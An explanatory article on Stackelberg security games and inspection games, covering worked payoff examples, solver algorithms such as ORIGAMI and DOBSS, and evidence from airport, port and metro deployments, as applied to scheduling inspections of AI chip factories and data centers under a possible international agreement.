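# Stackelberg security games for allocating scarce inspections across AI verification sites

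## What is a security game, and why would an inspector use one?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model for allocating guards or inspectors when there are too few to cover every place. One player, the defender, commits to the probabilities it will use to schedule visits at random. The other player, the attacker, learns those probabilities and then chooses a place to attack. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond. Airport police in Los Angeles began using such a model in 2007, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard followed. The related theory of inspection games is older and grew out of arms control in the 1960s. Under a treaty, the defender is an inspector and the attacker is a party that may cheat, so the two pairs of names are interchangeable.

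An inspectorate with forty sites to watch and staff for ten visits a month leaves thirty sites unvisited every month. If it visits the sites in a fixed order, anyone who learns the order knows which sites are safe for cheating, and for how long. If it visits only the ten most important sites, the other thirty are always safe. Choosing sites by lottery removes that certainty, because any site may be visited in any month. Equal odds are rarely best, though, since a violation at one site may be worth far more to the cheater than a violation at another. Security games are a method for setting each site's odds of a visit.

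### The model with two sites

Suppose an inspector must monitor two data centers, one large and one small, but can make only one visit a month. Each data center is a site, or target, which is a place that an inspector can visit and where a violation could happen. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Site of the violation | Cheater's payoff if no inspector comes | Cheater's payoff if the inspector comes | Inspector's payoff if no inspector comes | Inspector's payoff if the inspector comes |
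|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center | 4 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Small data center | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If the inspector always goes to the large site, the cheater gains 2 at the small one. Alternating between the sites is worse, because the cheater waits for a month when the inspector is at the small site and gains 4 at the large one.

A mixed strategy is a choice made by lottery with fixed odds, such as sending the inspector to the large site with a 60 percent chance and to the small site with a 40 percent chance. The coverage probability of a site is the chance that it receives a visit in a given period, here 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities match the lottery's odds when each trip visits one site, but they can differ when a trip visits several. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets. The defender's mixed strategy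 is a coin toss between a patrol that covers the first and second targets and one that covers the second and third. The coverage probabilities, which are all an attacker cares about, are therefore 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

If c is the coverage probability of a site, the cheater expects c times the payoff when the inspector comes, plus (1 − c) times the payoff when no inspector comes. With even odds in the two-site example, the cheater expects 1 at the large site and 0 at the small one, so it cheats at the large site and the inspector loses 2 on average. With odds of 60 to 40 in favor of the large site, the cheater expects 0.4 at either site. The inspector then loses 1.6 on average if the cheater picks the large site and 1.2 if it picks the small one. This improvement requires no extra staff, since the inspector still makes one visit a month.

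Commitment means binding oneself to stated odds before the other side chooses. A Strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment when the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favor. In the example, the inspector commits to the 60 to 40 lottery and the cheater violates at the small site, for an average loss of 1.2 to the inspector. Sinha, Fang and colleagues defend the rule about ties in their survey, *Stackelberg Security Games*, because the defender can usually bring about the favorable choice by moving the odds very slightly. At 61 to 39, the cheater expects 0.34 at the large site and 0.44 at the small one, so it prefers the small site outright, and the inspector's average loss rises only to 1.22.

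A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It suits situations where neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In the example, the inspector's odds are 60 to 40, the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium. The cheater also chooses at random, picking the large site one time in three and the small site two times in three, and the inspector loses 1.33 on average. The odds match because the example belongs to a large class of security games in which, as Korzhyk and colleagues proved, a defender's Stackelberg strategy is always also a Nash strategy. In these games, a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set.

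Outside that class, commitment can greatly change what the first player should do. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small game unrelated to security. The first player chooses between actions a and b, and the second between c and d. If the second player chooses c, the first player gets 1 from a and 0 from b. If the second player chooses d, the first player gets 3 from a and 2 from b. Action a is better either way, so the first player takes it when both move at once. The second player's best reply to a is c, so the first player gets 1. If the first player instead commits publicly to a coin toss between a and b, c and d give the second player equal payoffs. The tie-breaking rule then selects d, and the first player averages 2.5. In any game, the first player does at least as well in a Strong Stackelberg equilibrium as in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy.

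With more sites, the best coverage probabilities no longer follow the value of the sites in any simple way. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. An attack that meets no guard is worth 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the attacker, and the best coverage probabilities are about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66. The third target is worth four times as much as the first but gets the same coverage, because the attacker's penalty for being caught there is also four times as large. The second is worth twice as much as the first but gets less coverage, because the penalty there is also larger. Penalties partly substitute for guards, so an inspector who considered only the value of each site would allocate its visits badly.

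### What the standard model assumes

The calculations above rest on six assumptions.

1. **Known sites.** The defender has a full list of the places where an attack could happen.
2. **One attack at one site.** The attacker chooses a single target. If it can strike several at once, the defender's Stackelberg strategy may no longer be a Nash strategy, as Korzhyk and colleagues found in a relatively large number of the games they tested.
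3. **Known payoffs.** The defender knows what the attacker stands to gain and lose at each site. Korzhyk and colleagues regard this as an approximation at best. The burden falls on the defender, who needs the attacker's payoffs in order to calculate the odds, while an attacker who can see the odds has no need of the defender's payoffs.
4. **Observed odds.** The attacker learns the coverage probabilities, though not the result of any particular draw, and responds in the way that is best for it. Real attackers may decide that surveillance costs too much, especially against undercover officers and without an insider to help.
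5. **Credible commitment.** The defender follows the lottery even when the draw is inconvenient, and the attacker believes that it will.
6. **An outcome that depends only on coverage.** The payoffs depend on which site the attacker chose and whether the defender covered it. What the defender was doing at the other sites makes no difference.

The model's only restriction on the payoffs is that covering a site helps the defender and hurts the attacker if that site is attacked. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain, since an attacker may care about the cost or propaganda value of an attack when neither matters much to the defender.

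Some of these assumptions are easier to defend as cautious than as accurate. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose security games for auditing the data that train AI models, for evaluating the models and for deciding where to deploy them. They concede that attackers will seldom see the whole auditing policy, but they keep the fourth assumption because, they argue, a policy that survives partial leaks is likely to hold up in milder conditions too. That seems right, but the first two assumptions can't be defended as cautious. A defender who wrongly assumes that its list of sites is complete, or that the attacker will strike only once, is being too optimistic. A complete list is harder to guarantee for AI sites than for airport terminals, because a state can build a new site in secret.

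### Two lineages

The older line of work began with the problem of verifying a nuclear test ban. Inspectors would have had to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, with far more tremors to explain than they could visit. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modeled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962). The inspector can examine a fixed number of items or events out of a longer series, such as seismic events under a test ban or products from an assembly line under a limit on weapons. Dresher wanted to account for the possibility that the other side might tamper with the series to make detection less likely.

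Dresher's inspector spreads visits over time, whereas the defender in a security game spreads them over places. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the other side violates at most once and can see whether the inspector has already come. The inspector's payoff is -1 for an undetected violation, 1 for a detected one, and 0 for lawful conduct. If the inspector always visits in the first period, the other side can cheat undetected in the second, and if it always waits, the other side can cheat undetected in the first. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a general solution, which in this case has the inspector visit in the first period with probability one third.

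Models of this kind are inspection games, in which an inspector faces a party that can either comply with a rule or secretly break it. In the standard security game, the attacker always attacks somewhere, and the defender can only limit the damage. This difference is important for a treaty, because the purpose of inspecting is to make compliance the better option. In the example of the two data centers, suppose that complying is worth 0 to the cheater. With one visit a month, the best the inspector can do is to split the odds 60 to 40 between the sites, and cheating is still worth 0.4 more than complying.

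Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. Later writers called this inspector leadership, and it amounts to a Stackelberg commitment. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of inspection-game research into three phases that follow the arms control treaties. Work on the test ban, from about 1961 to 1968, was mostly game theory and paid less attention to measurement error. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought in material accountancy, which compares a state's records of nuclear material with inspectors' measurements and requires a good deal of statistics. From 1985, more intrusive agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons shaped the research, as did perceived failures of nuclear inspection in Iraq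 and North Korea.

The younger line comes from computer science. Its researchers wanted to calculate the best commitment when there are too many possible schedules to list, and Korzhyk and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm among its starting points. The first deployment came in 2007, when a program named ARMOR began to randomize police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport. The two lines share some researchers as well as mathematics. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, who both worked on arms control inspections, also wrote the analysis of leadership in games that the security game literature relies on for its treatment of ties. An inspectorate for AI would need the computer scientists' methods for allocating inspections across many unequal sites, and the arms controllers' models, in which the inspected party can choose to act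 lawfully.

### Sites under an agreement on AI

Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Most of the candidate sites for inspection are therefore the factories that make the chips, the data centers that run them, and the monitoring equipment that an agreement might install to count chips or record what they are doing. Inspectors would have to check that equipment for tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. A site is declared if a state has reported it to the inspectorate and undeclared otherwise. A lottery over a list of sites can send inspectors only to places on the list.

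The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), and on the principle that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As of December 2026, neither government has announced any inspections. Research on verification is further along than the diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. An international inspectorate would also meet political resistance. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies meet in Miami in mid-December, and Washington planned to press members not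 to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

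## How is the best random schedule calculated?

Anyone can find good odds for two sites by trying a few lotteries. With more sites, trial and error fails because the number of possible schedules grows very fast. An inspectorate that visits ten of forty sites each month can choose them in about 848 million ways. To avoid listing these combinations, researchers first calculate the coverage probability of each site, which takes only forty numbers. They then construct a lottery over actual visits that produces those probabilities.

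### Payoffs and the attack set

The calculation starts from the cheater's two payoffs at each site. Let g be the payoff from a violation if no inspector comes, and p the payoff if one does, which is usually negative. In this notation, the cheater's expected payoff at a site with coverage probability c is

c × p + (1 − c) × g, which equals g − c × (g − p).

The difference g − p is how much a guaranteed inspection would reduce the cheater's payoff. Where it is large, even a little coverage greatly reduces the payoff the cheater can expect.

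The attack set is the group of sites where the cheater's expected payoff is highest, given the current coverage. A cheater that responds optimally violates at one of these sites, so coverage added anywhere else is wasted. If several sites tie for the highest payoff, adding coverage to only some of them is also wasted, because the cheater can choose one of the others.

These two facts suggest a procedure. The inspector adds coverage to the most tempting site until it is no better for the cheater than the next one, then raises the coverage of both together until they match the one after that, and continues until the visits run out. To bring a site's expected payoff down to some level v, the inspector needs coverage of

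c = (g − v) / (g − p).

In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (2009), Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm named ORIGAMI, for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference". The cheater is indifferent among the sites in the attack set because each offers the same expected payoff.

### An example with three sites

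Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the cheater at site A, 6 at site B and 4 at site C if no inspector comes. If an inspector comes, the cheater loses 10 at any site. The inspector makes one visit per period. A guaranteed visit therefore lowers the cheater's payoff by 20 at A, 16 at B and 14 at C.

1. With no coverage anywhere, only A is in the attack set, at a payoff of 10. Lowering A to 6, the level of B, takes coverage of (10 − 6) / 20 = 0.2. That leaves 0.8 of a visit.
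2. A and B now tie at 6. Lowering both to 4, the level of C, takes total coverage of 6 / 20 = 0.3 at A and 2 / 16 = 0.125 at B. The inspector has now used 0.425 of a visit and has 0.575 left.
3. All three sites tie at 4, and there is no fourth site to wait for. The inspector divides the remaining 0.575 so that all three payoffs fall at the same rate, which means in proportion to 1/20, 1/16 and 1/14. A gets another 0.156, B another 0.195, and C gets 0.223.

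The final coverage probabilities are 47/103 (about 0.456) at A, 33/103 (about 0.320) at B and 23/103 (about 0.223) at C, which add up to one visit. The cheater's expected payoff is 90/103 (about 0.87) wherever it violates.

Once the attack set is known, a formula in *Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same answer in one step. The sum of g/(g − p) over the sites in the set is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.286 = 1.161. Subtracting the number of visits leaves 0.161. Dividing that by the sum of 1/20, 1/16 and 1/14, which is 0.184, again gives 0.87.

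| Rule for choosing the site | Coverage of A, B, C | Cheater expects at A | Cheater expects at B | Cheater expects at C | Cheater's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | 1, 0, 0 | −10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Equal odds | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 3.33 |
| Odds proportional to gain | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Best odds | 0.456, 0.320, 0.223 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

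Visiting every site with equal odds leaves site A too attractive to the cheater. Setting the odds in proportion to the gains removes most of the cheater's advantage but puts too much coverage on A. The cheater loses more from a visit to A than from a visit elsewhere, so A needs less than half of the coverage even though it offers half of the total gain.

Even with the best inspection odds, the cheater expects a payoff of 0.87 from a violation. A modeler can represent the choice not to attack, which here means complying, by adding a dummy target (Xu 2016, *The Mysteries of Security Games*). If complying is worth 0, the cheater will still violate. One visit per period therefore falls short of the deterrence threshold, the number of inspections at which a violation has no positive expected payoff at any site.

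### When ORIGAMI stops, and why its answer is optimal

In the three-site example, every site ends up in the attack set, but often the visits run out sooner. *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, a set of tutorial slides by An, Kiekintveld and Jiang from about 2012, works through a case with four flights and one air marshal. The flights are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an attacker who meets no marshal, and nothing to one who does. Lowering the attacker's expected payoff to 2 on the top two flights takes coverage of 0.5 and 0.33. Lowering it to 1 on the top three would take 0.75, 0.66 and 0.5, which is nearly two marshals. So the algorithm stops expanding the attack set and divides the remaining 0.17 among the top three flights, which end at 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. The fourth flight gets no coverage and needs none, because it is worth only 1 to the attacker, who expects about 1.85 from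 any of the other three.

ORIGAMI also stops when some site reaches a coverage of 1. Suppose a cheater at site A would keep a gain of 5 even after inspectors found the violation, perhaps because it had already finished training an AI model there. No schedule could then push the cheater's best payoff below 5, however many visits it included. With enough visits, the algorithm would send an inspector to A in every period and cover the other sites just enough to bring the cheater's expected payoff at each down to 5.

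The result is optimal. To do better, the inspector would need more coverage at the site the cheater attacks. That would lower the cheater's payoff there, so to keep the cheater from switching to another site, the inspector would also have to raise coverage at every other site in the attack set, and there is no coverage left. If the inspector took coverage from any other site instead, the cheater would attack that site.

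The inspector's own payoffs therefore don't affect the coverage, as long as a visit always helps the inspector and hurts the cheater. They matter only for deciding which of the tied sites the cheater is assumed to pick, an assumption tested in a later section. This could help with a treaty, because member states could agree on the odds of inspecting each site even if they disagree about how much a violation there would harm them. They would still have to agree on the cheater's gains and losses, which may be no easier, and a later section covers what happens if those estimates are wrong.

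The calculation is fast, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of sites. Shi and colleagues shortened it by using a binary search to find the size of the attack set. In 2009, the original version solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in an hour and a half.

### Turning coverage into visits

With one visit per period, this step is trivial. In the three-site example, the inspector can draw a whole number from 1 to 103 at random and go to A if it is 47 or less, to B if it is from 48 to 80, and to C otherwise.

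Scheduling several visits per period takes more care. Suppose that two inspectors must cover A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If the inspectorate drew separately for each site, it would need three visits 28 percent of the time and at most one visit 25 percent of the time. It should draw pairs of sites instead: A and B with a probability of 50 percent, A and C with 30 percent, and B and C with 20 percent. Both inspectors then always have work, and each site gets its intended coverage.

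Kiekintveld and colleagues showed that such a lottery always exists if any inspector can go to any site and each goes to only one. They found it by solving a system of equations with one unknown for every possible combination of sites, which is impractical for large problems. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a fast method that also works for inspectors with different skills. The method relies on the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem of 1946.

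To see how it works, suppose that one inspector can visit any of the three sites, while a colleague lacks the training for A. The best odds might look like this:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Colleague | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the generalist and the colleague drew their sites independently, they would meet at the same site 18 percent of the time and waste a visit. The theorem guarantees that whenever no row or column adds up to more than 1, a lottery over clash-free assignments can match every probability in the table. Here the lottery sends the generalist and the colleague, respectively, to A and B with probability 30 percent, to A and C with 30 percent, to B and C with 30 percent, and to C and B with 10 percent.

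Xu points out that an inspector with n sites never needs a lottery over more than n + 1 schedules. The inspectorate with forty sites could therefore write its plan for a month as a list of 41 schedules, each with a probability, and leave out the other 848 million.

### Travel and specialized inspectors

When one trip covers several sites, the coverage probabilities can't be chosen independently. The two patrols described earlier both include the second target, so no lottery over them can cover the first and third targets without also covering the second.

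A calculation can also return coverage that no lottery can deliver. An example from Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, adapted to inspections, has two regions with three sites each and three inspectors, each of whom makes one trip to any two sites within one region. If each of the six possible trips takes place with a probability of 0.5, the average number of trips is three, which matches the number of inspectors. Each site lies on two of the trips, so its coverage appears to be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a cheater appears to have no chance anywhere. But three trips can reach at most five of the six sites, because two inspectors are needed to cover one region completely and the third can reach only two sites in the other.

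Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr worked out which versions of the problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The others are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would also give a fast method for many problems in scheduling, routing and logic that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

| Sites visited on one trip | Any inspector can make any trip | Inspectors can make different trips |
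|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two, always one from each of two groups | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any two | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An air marshal's round trip is an example of a trip with one site from each of two groups, here outbound flights and return flights. The best schedule is easy to calculate if all marshals start from the same city, but hard if they start from different cities.

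Calculating the best schedule is NP-hard when each trip covers three sites. For example, with thirty sites, ten inspectors and a list of permitted trips, deciding whether ten trips on the list can reach every site is an instance of a classic NP-hard problem. If a violation is worth 1 to the cheater when no inspector comes and 0 otherwise, the best schedule holds the cheater to 0 exactly when ten such trips exist. Any program that calculates the best schedule therefore also solves this problem.

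Xu generalized this by relating it to a simpler problem, in which each site has a weight and the goal is to find the single feasible schedule that collects the most weight. A computer can find the best random schedule quickly if and only if it can solve this simpler problem quickly for any set of weights. Whether the calculation is easy or hard depends on which schedules are feasible, not on the payoffs. When inspectors can go anywhere, the simpler problem is solved by picking the sites with the largest weights. When each inspector has a limited set of sites, it becomes a matching problem, like assigning applicants to jobs, which computers solve easily. When each trip covers several sites, it becomes a covering problem, which is hard in general, though geography can make it easier. *Additive Security Games* (2022) describes earlier work on fast methods for trips that follow a path along a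 line or through a branching tree.

Problems that are hard in general can still be solvable in practice. ERASER, the main program that Kiekintveld and colleagues published alongside ORIGAMI, solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each site has a coverage probability and a yes-or-no variable that marks whether it is the one attacked. ERASER finds the coverage and the attacked site that together give the defender the highest payoff, choosing the attacked site only from the attack set. Unlike ORIGAMI, it works even if a visit does not always help the defender and hurt the attacker. It is slower, taking about 13 minutes for a game with 3,000 targets and 25 guards that ORIGAMI solved in seconds.

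An extended version, ERASER-C, adds trips and specialized guards. It can return coverage that no lottery can deliver, as in the example with two regions, but Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple approximations came close on realistic flight data. For longer trips, An and colleagues describe an exact method called branch and price. It starts with a few schedules and finds the best odds for choosing among them. It then searches for another schedule that would improve the result, adds it, and repeats until no new schedule helps.

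Time limits can cause a similar mismatch between averages and actual trips. An and colleagues show this with ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles metro. Their model treats each station at each time of day as a separate point, and a patrol as a path through these points. If patrols may last at most one hour, a simple calculation may produce a schedule with a two-hour patrol half of the time and no patrol otherwise. The average is one hour, but the two-hour patrols break the rule. Keeping a separate copy of the network of points for each starting time fixes this, because the calculation can then track how long each patrol has lasted. Schedules for inspectors who fly between countries and have a fixed number of working days would need the same correction.

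### Several types of cheater

So far the inspector has known the cheater's payoffs. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the inspector instead faces one of several types of cheater, each with its own payoffs, and knows only how likely each type is.

Suppose, in the three-site example, that a second type of cheater would gain 4 at A, 6 at B and 10 at C, the reverse of the first type. The inspection odds that hold the first type's expected gain to 0.87 would let the second type expect 5.53 by cheating at C. If the two types are equally likely, the odds that minimize the cheater's average gain are about 0.385 at A, 0.231 at B and 0.385 at C. Either type then expects to gain 2.31, compared with 0.87 when the inspector knows which type it faces.

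An inspector who wanted only to minimize the cheater's average gain could find these odds easily with a single linear program, which is the same kind of problem without whole-number unknowns. The problem is harder when the inspector's losses do not mirror the cheater's gains. The inspector may then prefer to steer one type of cheater toward a site where a violation does little harm, but the same odds must steer every type. With a single type, the inspector can solve one linear program per site to find the best odds that would lead the cheater there, then keep the best result. With several types, it has to consider combinations of sites, one for each type, and forty sites and five types give more than 100 million combinations.

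Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard in general. The large number of combinations would not prove this by itself, since a clever method might avoid most of them. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) extended the result to security games in which each type attacks a single site. The problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when all the payoffs are small whole numbers. Korzhyk and colleagues, in their comparison of Stackelberg and Nash strategies, cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation for Bayesian Stackelberg games in general, unless every problem in the family NP has a fast solution.

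DOBSS, the solver behind the Los Angeles airport program ARMOR, was an early practical method. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, observed that the types choose independently of one another, since only one of them will turn up. Earlier exact methods merged all the types into one artificial opponent, whose options were every combination of the types' choices. DOBSS keeps the types separate and uses one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a type with a site, so forty sites and five types need 200 variables. In the worst case it still has to search through all the combinations, but branch and bound, a standard technique, lets it discard large groups of them once it can show that none beats the best solution found so far.

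Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a guard patrols two houses at a time and a robber of uncertain type picks one to rob. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older exact methods took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, the older methods could not solve games with more than five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 400 seconds. But with seven houses, DOBSS solved almost no games with more than eight types within half an hour.

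DOBSS handles uncertainty about the opponent well, but it lists every possible assignment of guards. The airport's dog patrols, with six dog teams and eight terminals, had only 784 assignments, while a hypothetical week of air marshal schedules had about 85,000. DOBSS ran out of memory on the air marshal problem, and ERASER-C solved it in 1.57 seconds. In random games with 20 targets and five guards, DOBSS took almost five minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. But ERASER assumes a single type of attacker. An AI inspectorate would choose between them based on whether it had more trouble with the number of sites or with guessing what a state wanted from cheating.

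Later solvers could handle more types. One of them, HBGS, first solves small games that contain only a few of the types. Any combination of choices that is impossible in a small game is also impossible in the full game, so the solver can discard every larger combination that contains it. An and colleagues report that HBGS solved games with 50 types in about 55 minutes, although these had roughly 10³⁵ combinations of responses. Computers and general-purpose optimization software have improved in the more than ten years since. Computing power would probably not be the main constraint for an inspectorate with a few hundred sites and a handful of theories about a state's motives, at least if its trips were simple.

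Researchers still don't know exactly how hard the problem with several types is. In ordinary two-player games, a computer can find the best commitment quickly, but finding a Nash equilibrium seems to be hard. Conitzer notes in *Open problem* (2026) that security games with several types appear to reverse this. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, but Conitzer and three colleagues have an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium that seems to run fast, though they cannot prove that it always does. Conitzer also cites a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra, which indicates that in typical games of this kind it does not matter which Nash equilibrium each player has in mind. If the algorithm is as fast as it seems, an inspector facing too many types to calculate the best commitment could use a Nash strategy instead, though it might lose some of the benefit of moving first.

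All of these methods fix the lottery before the period begins. Games in which both sides move repeatedly are harder to solve, because the number of possible histories multiplies with each move. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) studies such a game, in which defending drones intercept attacking ones over a network of locations. Exact methods could not solve games that large, so the paper's algorithm, S2D2, computes an approximate Strong Stackelberg equilibrium. For networks with a suitable structure, the paper gives a limit on how far the answer can be from the best one. An inspectorate that wanted to redirect its teams during a trip, based on what they had found so far, would face this harder kind of problem.

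## Did randomized schedules work at airports and ports?

The schedules that US security agencies generated with these models seem to have been harder to predict than the old ones, and in one field trial they helped officers catch more fare evaders. Nobody has shown that they deterred a terrorist attack. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built the main systems and produced most of the evidence about them.

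### What the systems schedule

| System | User | What it schedules | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from August 2007 | Vehicle checkpoints on roads into the airport, and dog patrols among its eight terminals | Formulas from security experts, covering passenger numbers, the cost of buildings and publicity for the attacker |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service, from October 2009 | Air marshals on international flights | Experts' ratings of the attributes of flights |
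| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, from April 2011 | Start times, routes and activities of boat patrols in ports | A contractor's risk analysts, who estimated economic damage, injuries and deaths |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, in trials | Ticket checks on trains and in stations | Ticket prices and fines |

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects more than 400 US airports, also tried a system called GUARDS. Tambe, Jain and colleagues explain in *Game Theory for Security* that it chooses among hundreds of security activities that TSA officers cannot carry out all the time. The agency tested it at one undisclosed airport. When An and Tambe later wrote *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, they were still awaiting further results.

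Supplying payoffs for thousands of flights was difficult. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of IRIS with 2,571 flights in one week. With four payoffs per flight, the air marshals' staff would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. Instead, they rated general attributes of flights, and the program combined the ratings into a value for each flight. This took 114 numbers, and the total would not change with the number of flights. The attributes are confidential.

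Staff can overrule both ARMOR and IRIS. Airport police can force or forbid a checkpoint at a given place and time, or require at least one, and ARMOR warns them if this produces a checkpoint that would otherwise be very unlikely. IRIS users can change the value of a single flight, reassign marshals by hand, or draw another schedule from the same probabilities. Overrides change the real coverage probabilities, and so does redrawing if staff keep drawing until a schedule looks right. Jain and colleagues report that the airport's officers chose not to modify ARMOR's schedules.

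Random schedules often look wrong to the people who use them. Coast Guard staff noticed that PROTECT never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 test schedules, and asked whether the program was broken. It was not, because if each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two of those hours will have no patrol starts on average.

### Simulated attacks

Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR with a lottery that gave every terminal equal odds, using the airport's own game models for dog patrols. With six dog teams, the defender's average payoff was −1.47 under the lottery and 4.41 under ARMOR. With only three teams, ARMOR still averaged 1.11. The air marshal comparison used real flights but invented payoffs and staffing. In the largest region tested, equal odds did 19 percent worse than IRIS.

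The airport's former checkpoint schedules did worse than ARMOR's in tests against a simulated attacker. Officers had rotated checkpoints among the roads with some random changes, but had never used the same road two days in a row. The attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns, so it could exploit this habit.

The comparisons with equal odds are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers scored each schedule with the same payoffs and the same well-informed attacker that ARMOR and IRIS assume when they calculate the best schedule, so the best schedule could not score lower than any other. The simulations show how large the advantage would be if the model were right, but not whether it is.

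The simulations of TRUSTS were more informative because they tested the effect of interruptions, which the original model had left out. In early trials on the Los Angeles metro, interruptions broke up four of five patrol schedules. An officer who stopped to write a citation would miss the next train, making the rest of the schedule useless. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, simulated six patrols on one line. When officers abandoned their schedules after a delay, the share of riders who preferred not to pay rose from 11 percent with no chance of delay to 74 percent with a 5 percent chance.

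This small disruption probably had a large effect because the original schedule made paying only slightly better than evading for many riders, so a small drop in inspections led them all to evade at once. The researchers replaced the fixed schedules with a plan, loaded onto each officer's smartphone, that has instructions for every station and time. After a delay, the officer can request a new schedule from the current location. With this version, a 5 percent chance of delay barely raised evasion.

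### Before and after

By January 2009, police at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Jain and colleagues report that checkpoints detected 30 drug-related offenses in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before police began using ARMOR. They warn that this is weak evidence that ARMOR helped, because many other things changed, including the number of checkpoints. Drug finds are also a poor measure of whether a checkpoint would stop a bomber.

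The evidence for PROTECT comes mostly from Boston, where the Coast Guard first used it. According to Defense Media Network, the service chose Boston partly for its relatively simple geography, so success there does not guarantee success in a more complicated port. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) compares patrols before and after the Coast Guard adopted the system. The old schedules had a weekly pattern, with many patrols on one day and few on another, and they did not cover the most valuable areas consistently. Under PROTECT, the pattern disappeared and patrols visited those areas steadily.

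A Coast Guard team of mock attackers also assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view and judged that deterrence had improved. Boat crews had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT but reported some afterward, with no more boats or staff. However, the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the schedules. An and colleagues, who include Coast Guard staff, give no figures for either result.

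The change in patrol patterns is the most convincing part of this evidence because it doesn't depend on guesses about terrorists. People are bad at producing random sequences, and the old schedules in both Los Angeles and Boston had predictable patterns that a patient observer could have found.

### The fare inspection trial

The best field test of a security game took place on the Blue Line of the Los Angeles metro in July and August 2013. Over 21 weekdays, Delle Fave and colleagues compared TRUSTS schedules with schedules that chose each step at random with equal odds. Teams of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day and did not know which kind of schedule they were following.

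| Average per 30 minutes of patrol | TRUSTS (11 days) | Equal odds (10 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations for violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |

With TRUSTS, officers caught 63 percent more fare evaders and checked 59 percent more passengers. TRUSTS used ridership data to send them where there were more people to check. About 16 percent of the passengers they checked were evaders under either schedule, so TRUSTS did not make the officers better at picking out evaders.

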